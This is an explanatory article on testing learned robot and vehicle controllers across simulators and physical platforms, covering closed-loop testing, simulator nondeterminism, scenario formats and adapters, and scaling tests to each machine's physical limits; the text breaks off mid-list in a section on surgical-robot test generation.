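# Generating and transferring tests across robots, vehicles and simulators to evaluate learned controllers

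## What changes when the same controller is tested on another platform

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from training data how to turn sensor readings into movement commands, instead of following hand-written rules. Robotics papers call it a policy. Learned controllers steer cars, balance legged robots and guide drones and robot arms. Developers usually test them in one or more simulators, perhaps on a scale model, and then on a full-size vehicle or several different robots.

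Developers test controllers in simulation mainly because physical testing is slow and dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a preprint that maps 235 studies, that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show that an automated car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. Simulators are cheaper, but developers do not fully trust them. Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* and found that about 85% had used simulation for testing. Of the 28 who had at some point decided against simulation for a project, 15 gave a lack of realism as a reason.

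### The closed loop

At each step the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image or a speed, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. The machine moves, and its new position determines the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the controller's outputs affect its later inputs.

A small output error can shrink or grow in this loop, depending partly on the machine. Suppose a car is x metres off the centre of its lane, the controller applies a correction of −k·x, and the car shifts sideways by b metres per unit of correction. The next offset is then (1 − b·k)·x. With k = 1 and b = 1.5, the offset switches sides and halves at every step, shrinking from 10 cm to 0.1 mm after ten steps. With the same controller on a car that responds more sharply, with b = 2.1, the offset grows by a tenth at every step, from 10 cm to 26 cm after ten steps.

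A test on recorded data is open-loop, meaning that the network's output doesn't affect the next image. Engineers feed stored images to the network and compare each output with the correct one. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared this with closed-loop testing, in which the network steers the car. They ran three neural networks that steer from camera images through 90 simulated road scenarios each, using both kinds of test. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was under 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In all but two of those disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario the error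 on every image was below 1°, but the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre because the small errors accumulated.

The percentages depend on the thresholds. Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° threshold from a car driving at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, and a smaller error would make a faster car drift a metre. The finding that nearly all the disagreements go in the same direction is more robust.

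Lower open-loop error does not reliably mean better driving either. *VISTA 2.0* (2021), which presents a driving simulator built on recorded sensor data, compares two learned steering controllers. The one with the lower open-loop error strayed further from the lane centre when it drove. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical tests of driving networks, cites an earlier finding by Codevilla and colleagues that two networks with similar prediction errors can differ substantially in how well they drive.

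Theory also gives reason for caution about controllers that learn by imitation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic controller that copies an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even on a stable machine, where disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof sets up two machines, each with an expert that stabilises it but would not stabilise the other, and gives the learner too little data to tell which machine it has. However the learner matches the expert, it destabilises one of them. This is a worst case on systems built for the proof. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and in the paper's simulations, controllers that commit to several actions at a time also avoided it. Still, the proof shows why a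 good match to the expert's data is weak evidence of how a controller will behave on a machine with different dynamics.

### Test cases, oracles and a worked example

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a test by four parts: the system under test, its environment, its task, and an oracle that compares actual with expected behaviour. Leaving the machine out of the definition makes it easier to describe moving a test between machines. A scenario describes the surroundings, the other actors and the task over time. A test case is a scenario with every parameter fixed, plus an oracle, the rule for judging whether a recorded run passes or fails. The platform is the machine that runs the test, including its body, sensors, actuators and onboard computer, or the simulator that replaces it.

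Take a test case in which a car drives at 15 m/s, an obstacle appears 25 m ahead, and the oracle fails any run in which the car touches it. Vehicles A and B run the same controller, which commands full braking at once. The stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. Vehicle A has a delay of 0.2 s and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 3 + 14.1 = 17.1 m and passes. Vehicle B has a delay of 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m and fails, hitting the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The controller received the same observation and gave the same command both times.

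The formula also shows that the difference in brakes decides the verdict here. B would stop in 21.6 m and pass if it had A's brakes, but it would need 25.5 m and still fail if it had A's delay instead. The two vehicles get different verdicts only between about 13.5 and 18.5 m/s. Below that range both stop in time, and above it both hit the obstacle. The agreement rate, the share of test cases that get the same verdict on two platforms, therefore depends heavily on which test cases the tester picks.

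### Four changes of platform

Moving a controller from one simulator to another changes the images, the physics and the timing, even though no physical robot or vehicle is involved. These changes can affect whether the controller passes a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example in which one lane-keeping model, tested on the same road, failed in the simulators Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity. A later section covers how often simulators agree.

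Moving a controller from a simulator to a physical machine exposes it to effects that the simulator simplified. Birchler and colleagues list motor torque, play in the gears, sensor noise, delays and reflections in camera images. Researchers call the resulting difference between simulation and reality the reality gap.

A scale model and a full-size vehicle are both physical, but not all quantities shrink by the same factor. Suppose a one-tenth-scale model of vehicle A drives at 1.5 m/s with the same delay and deceleration as the full-size car. It travels 0.3 m during the delay and only 0.14 m while braking. The distance travelled during the delay is two thirds of the model's stopping distance, but less than a fifth of the full-size car's. A test on the model would therefore mostly measure the delay in the electronics. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the more general point that physical tests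 on small research cars such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH do not by themselves establish that results transfer to full-size vehicles.

The last change is from one robot body to another, such as between two legged robots with different leg lengths, or from a legged robot to an arm. Even the controller's outputs may then no longer match the robot's joints. For example, a network with one output for each of twelve joints does not fit a robot with six.

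Testers can also change a platform in part:

- In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs against a simulated environment.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical hardware such as the onboard computer receives simulated inputs.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical vehicle drives in a partly or wholly virtual environment.

These labels don't show which parts are real, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record six parts separately for every study: scenario, other actors, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its driving software.

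### What can happen to a verdict

The source is the platform where a test first ran, and the target is the platform it moves to. The examples below use vehicles A and B and the obstacle at 25 m.

| Outcome | Source | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test cannot run | Pass or fail | No verdict | The controller needs a laser scanner, and B has only a camera |
| The verdict holds | Pass or fail | Same verdict, same cause | At 12 m/s both vehicles stop in time |
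| False alarm | Fail | Pass | At 15 m/s, first on B, then on A |
| Missed failure | Pass | Fail | At 15 m/s, first on A, then on B |
| Same verdict, different cause | Fail | Fail | On A, glare delays the brake command; on B, the brakes are too weak |

Tests that cannot run are common enough to affect how researchers design studies. In the manuscript *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied two driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. In CARLA they used TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a camera, a laser scanner and a speedometer. TransFuser++ could not run in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation, because the simulators' sensor models, data formats and interfaces differ, so they used another learned controller there.

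A false alarm wastes engineers' time on a defect that exists only in the simulator. A missed failure is usually worse because the defect goes into service; Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence. The case in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because an agreement rate counts it as a success, even though repairing the cause on A would leave B as unsafe as before.

### Simulator runs that do not repeat

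The table is based on the assumption that a platform always gives the same verdict for a test case, but many simulators do not. Osikowicz and colleagues ran TransFuser++ ten times through each of 220 CARLA scenarios without changing anything between runs, and the number of safety violations varied in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In one of them, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one from which the controlled car recovered. In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. These figures cannot be used to rank the simulators, because the controllers and scenarios differed. The 43.6% also includes scenarios that failed in every run but with varying numbers of violations.

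A test's verdict can also change between runs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a test "soft flaky" to the extent that its fitness value, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, varies between runs. They call it "hard flaky" if that variation makes it pass in some runs and fail in others. Across five set-ups in CARLA and BeamNG, with controllers ranging from conventional to fully learned, between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky. In one pair of runs from the same starting scene, the car missed a bicycle the first time and hit it the second.

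Repeated runs of the same simulation can differ partly because many simulators get their physics and graphics from game engines, which carry out tasks in parallel without guaranteeing their order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) investigates how much the paths of vehicles and pedestrians at a T-junction vary as a result. Rounding errors and dependence on the computer's clock may add to the variation. In the CARLA runs of Osikowicz and colleagues, 217 of the 220 scenarios had diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the way the simulator sets up a scene is a cause. The controller can also contribute. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a preprint, repeated one simulation 30 times with a conventional motion controller and found that the results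 varied even without sensor noise. It attributes the variation to unsynchronized processes and to the mathematical solver inside the controller.

Variation between runs can look like a difference between platforms. Suppose a test fails in half of all runs on two identical platforms. If it is run once on each, the verdicts will differ half the time. At a failure rate of 10%, they will still differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). When they differ, a tester who relied on those two runs would report a false alarm or a missed failure, even though the platforms are the same. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a preprint on driving and robot navigation, accordingly treats a single CARLA run as one sample of the outcome.

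The remedy is to repeat each test on each platform and compare failure rates. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Even ten runs can miss an intermittent failure, because a test that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

### The controller or the platform

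If the verdict still changes when the tests are repeated, the tester has to determine whether the fault is in the controller or the platform. In the braking example, exchanging one property at a time pointed to B's brakes. If the obstacle had been visible from 40 m, B could have stopped, so the fault would be in a controller that waited until 25 m to brake, which is too late for that vehicle. Physical measurements can also expose a faulty simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a preprint, compares a learned controller's simulated stunt driving with measurements from a real vehicle under matched conditions. The simulated and measured rotation of the car agreed. The errors in sideways acceleration and roll contradicted each other, because more sideways acceleration produces more roll on a physical vehicle. This is a reason to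 suspect the simulator before the controller.

Testers also need to know whether evidence from one platform holds on another, even when no verdict has changed. A simulator may reproduce the brakes well but the camera badly. A pass is then some evidence about stopping distance but little evidence about whether the network will recognise the obstacle. Published studies often check only one aspect of the match between platforms. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 61 report measurements from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

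## Writing a test that several platforms can run

Verdicts from two platforms are comparable only if both ran the same test. Simulators use different file formats, test tracks don't use them at all, and each platform has its own defaults for whatever the test leaves unspecified. Engineers therefore write the test in a platform-independent form and connect each platform to it through an adapter, which is software that translates in both directions between the test and the platform.

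### From a sentence to fixed values

Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, and a concrete scenario gives every parameter one value. A pedestrian-crossing test looks like this at each level:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car |
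| Logical | The car drives at 8–14 m/s. The pedestrian stands 3–6 m from the middle of the car's path, sets off when the front bumper is 20–40 m from the crossing line, and walks at 1–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Car 10 m/s, starting point 4.5 m, trigger distance 30 m, walking speed 1.5 m/s |

In the concrete scenario, the pedestrian reaches the middle of the car's path after 3 s (4.5 ÷ 1.5). If the car doesn't brake, its bumper reaches the same point at the same time (30 ÷ 10). The scenario becomes a test case once it has an oracle that fails any run in which the car touches the pedestrian.

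Many combinations from the ranges test nothing. With the same distances, a car at 14 m/s reaches the crossing line after 2.1 s, when a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s is still 2.4 m from the middle of its path. The car gets past whatever the controller does. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter in the specification of a scenario language from the association that publishes many of the car industry's data standards, describes a further level that helps here. An abstract scenario is machine-readable, but it expresses the intent as constraints. For the pedestrian test the constraint would be

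d/v = y/w,

where d is the trigger distance, v the car's speed, y the pedestrian's starting distance and w the walking speed. At 14 m/s and 1 m/s, d would have to be at least 42 m even for the nearest starting point, which is outside the range, so a tool would reject that pair of speeds. ASAM also warns that ranges can contain combinations that are physically impossible, a problem for the next section.

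Even a concrete scenario can leave some motion unspecified. ASAM distinguishes between concrete scenarios that fix every actor's position at every moment and those that fix only attributes such as speed, leaving the tool to compute the trajectories. The pedestrian test is of the second kind because it doesn't specify how quickly the pedestrian accelerates to 1.5 m/s.

For this reason, *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing* (Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller, 2023) adds a last step, the instantiated scenario. It includes everything the test set-up determines before the run starts, such as the materials of objects. The paper's example is fog, which a two-dimensional simulator may represent as sensor noise and a three-dimensional one may draw. In a field test the fog is real, but nobody can control it. Instantiated scenarios therefore always differ at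 least slightly between platforms, even when the concrete scenario is the same.

### From the concrete scenario to a verdict

The adapter for the pedestrian test has four jobs on every platform:

1. It sets up the scene. In a simulator it loads a straight road and places the car and the pedestrian. On a test track, staff mark the crossing line and put a dummy on a motorised rig.
2. It starts the controller, connecting the camera to the network's input and the network's output to the brakes and steering, with the car already at 10 m/s.
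3. It triggers the event by comparing the bumper's distance from the crossing line with 30 m at every step, and starts the pedestrian when the car is close enough.
4. It records a trace containing the time, the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed and heading, and the controller's commands.

The trace must use the same units and reference points on every platform. The oracle then reads only the trace, so the same rule applies to the simulated and the physical run. If each platform applied its own pass/fail rule, a difference between the rules could be mistaken for a difference in driving.

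*DriveTester* (2024), which presents a platform for testing driving software in simulation, splits this work between two adapters. One matches the parameters a test generator varies to the features the simulator supports. The other converts the simulator's recordings into the feedback the generator needs, such as the car's trajectory. With these adapters, four existing test generators run on the platform without changes to their core algorithms.

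### What the shared formats settle

An adapter is easier to write if the platforms already read a common format. OpenDRIVE, which ASAM (2026) updated to version 1.9.0 in May 2026, describes the static road: its geometry, lanes, markings and signals. OpenSCENARIO describes what moves on that road and exists in two forms.

OpenSCENARIO XML (version 1.4.0; ASAM, 2026) is a file format for precise scenarios built from triggers and actions. In the pedestrian test, the trigger is the car coming within 30 m and the action is the pedestrian walking. OpenSCENARIO DSL (version 2.2.0; ASAM, 2026) is a programming language for abstract, logical and concrete scenarios, and it can also express checks and coverage measures. A program in Scenic, a language from academic research, defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each random draw that meets the program's conditions is a concrete scenario.

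These formats leave a lot to the platform. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML specification lists test verdicts, models of driver behaviour and detailed vehicle dynamics as out of scope. A file can specify the weather, but not how a simulator should interpret it. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) to version 2.2.0 of the DSL, the language has no built-in function for the distribution of parameter values, so users have to supply one. ASAM acknowledges on its XML format page that the same description will not necessarily produce the same results in different simulators.

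Simulators also differ in how much of a standard they support. According to its documentation, openPASS, an open-source traffic simulator from the Eclipse Foundation, does not support groups of actors and adds its own extension for random mixes of traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of motorway scenarios in the ASAM formats, needed tool-specific adaptations for the two simulators used to test it, esmini and CARLA.

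Converting between formats can also change what a scenario does. *Automatic Traffic Scenario Conversion from OpenSCENARIO to CommonRoad* (2023) presents a converter that runs the original scenario in a simulation tool to find out how its actors move, so the translation depends on the tool. If this turns a pedestrian's movement into a fixed path, the pedestrian would no longer wait for the car under test to come within 30 m.

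### One catalogue in three simulators, one script on two robots

A shared test file doesn't help much if every simulator moves the surrounding traffic differently. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (Geller, Becker and colleagues, 2026, preprint) avoids this by using two standard interfaces to move the traffic model between simulators along with the test. The Functional Mock-up Interface packages a model with declared inputs and outputs so that different simulators can load it. The Open Simulation Interface defines the messages, such as lists of nearby objects and lanes. At each time step, the simulator sends the model its surroundings, and the model returns the new position of the car it controls.

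The same package ran unmodified in openPASS, CARLA and CarMaker, a commercial simulator that specialises in vehicle dynamics. Geller and colleagues also wrote a catalogue of 13 scenarios that all three simulators can execute, with pass/fail criteria such as a minimum time gap to the car ahead. They tested the traffic model itself, which follows hand-written rules and is not a learned controller.

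Their evidence that the model behaves consistently across simulators is limited. The published measurements come from openPASS, where the model settled at the intended gap of 2 s behind a slower car. For the other two simulators, they report only that the results were qualitatively similar, and they advise caution because each simulator has its own time steps and dynamics.

In *Scenario Execution for Robotics*, Pasch, Mirus and colleagues (2024) used the same script in simulation and on physical robots. Their Python library reads a scenario written in an earlier release of OpenSCENARIO DSL, checks that every parameter has a value and converts the scenario into a behaviour tree, a structure that determines which action runs next. Plugins handle the parts specific to each simulator or robot. If parameters have lists of values, the library writes one concrete scenario for each combination. For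 example, two kinds of laser scanner fault, each set to eight levels, gave 64 scenarios.

For the physical test, Pasch and colleagues used two small wheeled TurtleBot4 robots. One drove to a goal using conventional navigation software, and when it reached a certain point, the other drove into its path. The script was the same as in simulation except for the locations, which depend on the map. However, the trigger used the first robot's true position in simulation and the robot's own estimate of its position in the physical test. If that estimate is off, the second robot starts too early or too late, and the first faces a different test even though the script is the same. Pasch and colleagues suggest using an external tracking system instead.

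### OpenCat: the same roads, different verdicts

Ali's doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2025/26 academic year), investigated whether a test's verdict carries over when its scene is translated as well as possible. The tests came from *SensoDat* (Birchler and Kehrer, 2024), a public dataset of 32,580 simulated driving tests with recordings from 81 simulated sensors. The tests ran in the simulator BeamNG with its built-in driver, a conventional controller that knows the exact course of the road. The car passed if it stayed in its lane, which it did in 19,926 tests (61%).

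SensoDat's roads are in OpenDRIVE format, which the Udacity driving simulator cannot read. Udacity builds its roads from Catmull-Rom splines, smooth curves drawn through control points. Ali's converter, OpenCat, reads the geometry of each OpenDRIVE road, works out the left and right edges from the lane widths, averages them to get a centreline and draws a spline through its points.

Ali converted all 32,580 roads and reports a geometric accuracy of 100% and an R² of 1, which means that the spline points reproduce all the variation in the original points. These scores are easier to reach than they look. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) explains that such a spline passes through all its control points except the outermost two. OpenCat calculates one spline point per segment, so the points it compares match closely largely because of how the spline is constructed, and the match is little evidence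 of accuracy along the road between them. The accuracy score also divides the average error by the diagonal of a box around the road. If a road fills the permitted area of 250 by 250 units, an average error of one unit would still score 99.7%.

Ali then ran the converted tests in Udacity with DAVE-2, a neural network that learned from human driving to steer from camera images. A test failed if the car strayed more than 3 m from the lane centre. This time 32,035 tests passed (98%) and 545 failed. At least one of the tests counted as a failure strictly had no verdict, because the road's start and end overlapped and the simulator couldn't place the car.

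Ali compares pass rates, not individual tests, but the totals limit how many verdicts can have stayed the same. At most 545 of the 12,654 tests that originally failed can have failed again, so at least 12,109 tests, or 37% of the total, changed from fail to pass. These are false alarms if BeamNG is the source. Between 59.5% and 62.8% of all tests must have kept the same verdict.

Ali gives three explanations:

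- The simulators differ. BeamNG models tyres and a deformable car body in detail, so its cars can slip and are harder to control. Udacity has simpler physics and plainer graphics, which may suit DAVE-2.
- The controllers differ. BeamNG's driver knows the road ahead, but it may put a comfortable ride before staying in the lane.
- The oracles may differ, because SensoDat's documentation doesn't give the exact distance at which a test fails. Ali expects this to account for only a small part of the gap.

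Conversion errors could have raised the pass rate, although Ali rules them out on the grounds that they would have lowered it. A spline that rounds off sharp bends makes a road easier to drive, and it can match the original road closely in position without matching it in curvature.

The computer may also have affected the results. Ali ran some test campaigns on Windows and others on macOS, and describes the results as nearly identical. But in the 13 campaigns listed under the road generator Frenetic, about 6% of the tests failed on Windows and about 1% on macOS. Each campaign ran on only one system, so the roads differed too, and the gap could come from the computer, the roads or both.

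The same applies to the main result, where the simulator, the controller and possibly the oracle all changed at once. It is therefore unclear how much each contributed to the 37 percentage points. Running DAVE-2 in BeamNG on the same roads with the same 3 m limit would isolate the effect of the simulator. The study does establish that a pass or fail label applies only to a particular combination of road, controller, simulator and oracle. Testers can reuse SensoDat's roads, but they need to run them again to get labels for a new combination.

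### Where translation fails

Small errors in an adapter can change a verdict. Suppose the controller in the pedestrian test brakes 1.2 s after the pedestrian sets off, when the bumper is 18 m from the crossing line. Vehicle B from the previous section, with its slow and weak brakes, needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it stops 3 m short of the line and passes.

Coordinate frames are a common source of such errors. ASAM's *Coordinate systems* puts a vehicle's origin on the ground under the middle of its rear axle. If the adapter measures the 30 m from there and the bumper is 3.8 m further forward, the pedestrian sets off when the bumper is 26.2 m away. Braking then begins at 14.2 m, and B hits the pedestrian at about 2.8 m/s. ASAM's y-axis also points to the left of the vehicle, so in a simulator whose y-axis points right, the pedestrian comes from the wrong side unless the coordinates are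 converted. Conversion tools have to handle these differences explicitly. MathWorks' *Export Driving Scenario to ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML File* lists the formulas its software uses to recalculate the positions of the axles and the centre of the vehicle.

A delay in starting an event can also use up B's 3 m margin, which equals 0.3 s of travel at 10 m/s. A platform that checks the trigger only every half second may start the pedestrian up to half a second late, which equals 5 m of travel at that speed.

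The other actors may also move differently. According to ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, the way a platform carries out an action is outside the standard. Suppose one simulator starts the pedestrian at full walking speed and another accelerates it at 0.5 m/s². In the second simulator, the pedestrian is still 1.6 m from the middle of the car's path when a 4.5 m long car that never brakes has gone by, so a controller that ignores pedestrians would pass the test.

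Sensor placement affects the network's input. On a flat road, a pedestrian's feet appear at the same height in the image whether the pedestrian is 42 m from a level camera mounted 1.4 m above the ground or 30 m from one mounted at 1.0 m. A network that learned to estimate distance with the higher camera could therefore overestimate distances by 40% with the lower one and brake too late.

The action command needs a unit as well. OpenSCENARIO XML defaults to metres, seconds and radians, but this applies only to the scenario file, not to the network's outputs. If the network outputs 1.0 for full braking and the platform interprets it as a deceleration of 1 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop even without delay. A wrong steering scale makes the controller's corrections grow instead of shrink, as they did with the sharper-responding car in the previous section.

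An oracle may depend on a signal that only one platform provides. A simulator can report every contact and the true position of every object. Winkelmann and colleagues note that true positions are available only in virtual tests. On a track, the oracle must calculate the gap between car and pedestrian from measured positions. If those are accurate to 0.3 m, the car may have touched the pedestrian even when the measured gap is 0.2 m, so the verdict should be inconclusive. Testers can make the comparison between platforms fairer by adding the same measurement error to the simulator's trace before the oracle evaluates it.

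A dry run exposes some of these errors with little effort. If the car drives at a constant 10 m/s with the controller switched off, its bumper and the pedestrian should reach the same point 3 s after the trigger on every platform. A deviation suggests a fault in the coordinates, the timing or the pedestrian's movement. The dry run cannot reveal a misplaced camera or a brake command in the wrong unit, because the car doesn't use the camera or brake commands when the controller is off.

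## Adapting tests to what each machine can physically do

Even with a perfect adapter, a test that is trivial for one machine may be impossible for another to pass, and some tests cannot run at all on some machines. A delivery robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, for example, cannot approach an obstacle at 15 m/s. Testers who move a test to another machine therefore have to decide whether to keep its physical values or its difficulty, and then check that the new machine can run the adapted test.

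### Equal values or equal difficulty

Vehicles A and B from the first section both drove at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 25 m ahead, but the test was harder for B. A needs 17.1 m to stop, so it had nearly 1.5 times the distance it needed. B needs 30 m and had only 0.83 times that. A tester can make the difficulty equal by placing the obstacle at a fixed multiple of each vehicle's stopping distance. A multiple of 1.2, for example, puts the obstacle 20.5 m ahead of A and 36 m ahead of B.

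Tests that use the same values on every machine show whether a machine is safe in a particular place. If a pallet falls off a lorry 25 m ahead, B will hit it because its brakes cannot stop it in that distance. Tests that are equally difficult for every machine show whether the controller makes good use of its machine. If the pallet lands at 1.2 times each vehicle's own stopping distance, a controller that brakes at once passes on both vehicles, so weak brakes do not explain a failure on B.

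However, difficulty has no single measure. With the obstacle at 1.2 times the stopping distance, A has 3.4 m to spare, which it covers in 0.23 s, and B has 6 m, which it covers in 0.4 s. A controller that takes 0.3 s to recognise the obstacle therefore fails on A and passes on B. To give both vehicles 0.3 s to spare, a tester would have to place the obstacle at 21.6 m for A and 34.5 m for B. With the same camera, an obstacle 36 m away also appears only 57% as tall as one 20.5 m away, so a test that is equally demanding for braking can be harder for the network's vision in B.

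Even with the same time to impact, a test can still be harder for one vehicle than for another. According to Seiniger's (2021) slides on automatic emergency braking, a car driver can steer around an obstacle until about 1 s before impact, and a truck driver until about 2 s before. At 1.5 s, only the car driver can still steer around it.

ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Robot Capabilities and Remote Operator Proficiency* (2022) allows both choices. In the test, a robot repeatedly crosses a wooden rail that lies diagonally across its path. The tester sets the width of the apparatus to 30, 60, 120 or 240 cm, and all other dimensions scale with it. A single rail is 2.5 cm high at a width of 30 cm and 10 cm high at 120 cm. The tester may choose the width to match the place where the robot will work, the size of the robot, or both. Matching the place keeps the dimensions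 the same for every robot, while matching the robot's size comes closer to keeping the difficulty the same. ASTM International rules out comparing results from different widths. The standard is mainly for remotely operated robots, but testers can also use it for autonomous functions that assist the operator.

### What exact scaling would require

Engineers who test scale models of ships and aircraft use a stricter rule. They combine the quantities in a problem into unitless ratios, and two systems are dynamically similar if all the ratios match. The preprint *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) explains that the same unitless equation then describes both systems.

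The braking problem has four quantities: the obstacle distance d, the speed v, the delay t and the deceleration a. They reduce to two ratios, d·a/v² and a·t/v, and a vehicle stops in time if

d·a/v² ≥ a·t/v + 1/2.

At 15 m/s, a·t/v is 0.107 for A and 0.167 for B, so moving the obstacle alone cannot make the two tests similar. B would have to drive at 23.4 m/s towards an obstacle 80 m ahead. Its run would then match A's with all distances multiplied by 3.9 and all times by 2.5. But B would be driving at 84 km/h and A at 54 km/h, so the test would no longer represent the same kind of road.

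The rule also shows how to fix the one-tenth-scale test from the first section, in which the delay made up most of the stopping distance. With the same deceleration as the full-size car, the model car would have to drive at 4.7 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, and its delay would have to shrink from 0.2 s to 0.06 s. The speed is easy to change, but the delay depends on the electronics and software.

*Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (2023) shows that a controller, even a black box, transfers exactly between dynamically similar systems if engineers scale its inputs and outputs. If the systems' dimensionless ratios do not match, exact transfer is not guaranteed without further assumptions. Some inputs are also harder to scale than others. Engineers can simply multiply a speed reading by 2.5, but a camera image has no equivalent factor. For most learned controllers, tests on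 different machines will therefore be only approximately equal in difficulty, and only for one property of the machine, such as its brakes.

### Hard routes that a drone can fly

Whichever choice testers make, the machine must be able to run the test. The feasible test domain is the set of test inputs that satisfy the task's constraints and that a given machine can physically carry out. *Feasible and Stressful Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots* (Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method for staying within this domain. It generates drone routes, each a series of waypoints in a cube with sides of 30 m.

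The method relies on a kinematic and dynamic model, a set of equations that predict how a drone's position, speed and tilt change when its motors turn at given speeds. It builds a route in four steps:

1. The software scatters 250 waypoints at random through the cube.
2. It takes the drone's current state, tries five speeds for each of the four motors and calculates where each of the 625 combinations would take the drone in one time step. The volume enclosing these positions is the space the drone can reach.
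3. It extends the route to every waypoint in that space and discards the rest.
4. A scoring model estimates how much stress each new route would cause, and the search continues from the five routes with the highest scores.

In two hours, the software produced 85 valid routes of eight waypoints using the full model. It found none without the model, or with a limit based only on the drone's top speed. For the shortest routes, these simpler methods produced more valid routes than the full model, because a few waypoints chosen at random are often flyable. The same model also checked the routes, so "valid" means valid according to that model. The route builder also simplifies by assuming that the drone is level at every waypoint.

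Hildebrandt and colleagues measured stress mainly as the drone's largest deviation from the straight lines between waypoints. They tried a scoring model trained on earlier simulated flights and three handwritten scoring rules, one favouring high speed alone and the others favouring high speed with turns of 90° or 180°. Compared with random valid routes, the best handwritten rule raised stress by 56% on average and the learned model by 41%. The 56% figure uses whichever rule worked best for each controller, so testers who must choose a rule in advance may see a smaller increase.

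The best rule depended on the controller, although all four flew the same simulated drone. High speed worked best against two controllers that steer from waypoint to waypoint, raising stress by 70% and 76%. Turns of 90° raised stress by 69% for a controller that plans smooth curves. For a controller that flies at a constant 2 m/s, turns of 180° worked best but raised stress by only 10%. A route that is hard for one controller may therefore be easy for another on the same machine. All four controllers were conventional, and only the scoring model involved learning.

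In a preliminary follow-up, Hildebrandt and colleagues flew a commercial drone, the Parrot Anafi, whose control software is not public. Routes scored by a model trained in simulation increased the largest deviation by 26% on average in simulation and by a similar amount in physical flights. Wind and GPS errors made the physical results vary more. About 70% of these routes took the physical drone more than 4 m off course, compared with 30% of the unscored routes.

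LESS Lab, which developed the method, notes that every mobile robot has its own physical constraints. Moving the method to another drone therefore means replacing the model and generating new routes. The simulated racing drone reaches 18 m/s and the Anafi 15 m/s, so flying a 17 m horizontal leg in one second is within the top speed of the racing drone but not the Anafi.

Discarding unflyable routes makes sense when judging a controller, because no controller could fly them. But it can hide important information about whether the drone suits a job. If an inspection requires a turn that the drone can't make, that is a reason not to use the drone, and the tester should record the rejected route as a limitation of the machine.

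### Building the feasible test domain from the task

The drone method has to check candidate waypoints against the model one at a time. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) instead describes the task in coordinates that already satisfy its main constraint. Its example is a simulated five-motor surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. The needle must always pass through the same small entry port, which acts as a pivot, and its tip must not touch the surrounding tissue. The software under test is conventional, not learned.

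The five motor settings are poor test inputs, because most combinations would move the needle away from the port. The position of the needle tip is a poor input too, because it doesn't show whether the robot can reach that position. Jiang and colleagues instead construct the tests as follows:

1. **Choose task coordinates.** Two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, give the direction of the needle, and t gives its depth. Together they form a test input ω = (θ₁, θ₂, t). The tip is at p + t·n(θ₁, θ₂), where p is the entry port and n the direction of the needle. Every such needle passes through the port. The set of these states is what they call the task manifold.
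2. **Apply the task constraints, C_task.** The needle must fit through the entry channel and the tip must start inside the eye. For each direction this leaves a range of depths. By the dimensions given in the preprint, the eye's geometry allows 20.3 mm when both angles are zero, but only 8.3 mm when one angle is at one end of its range of ±47.4°.
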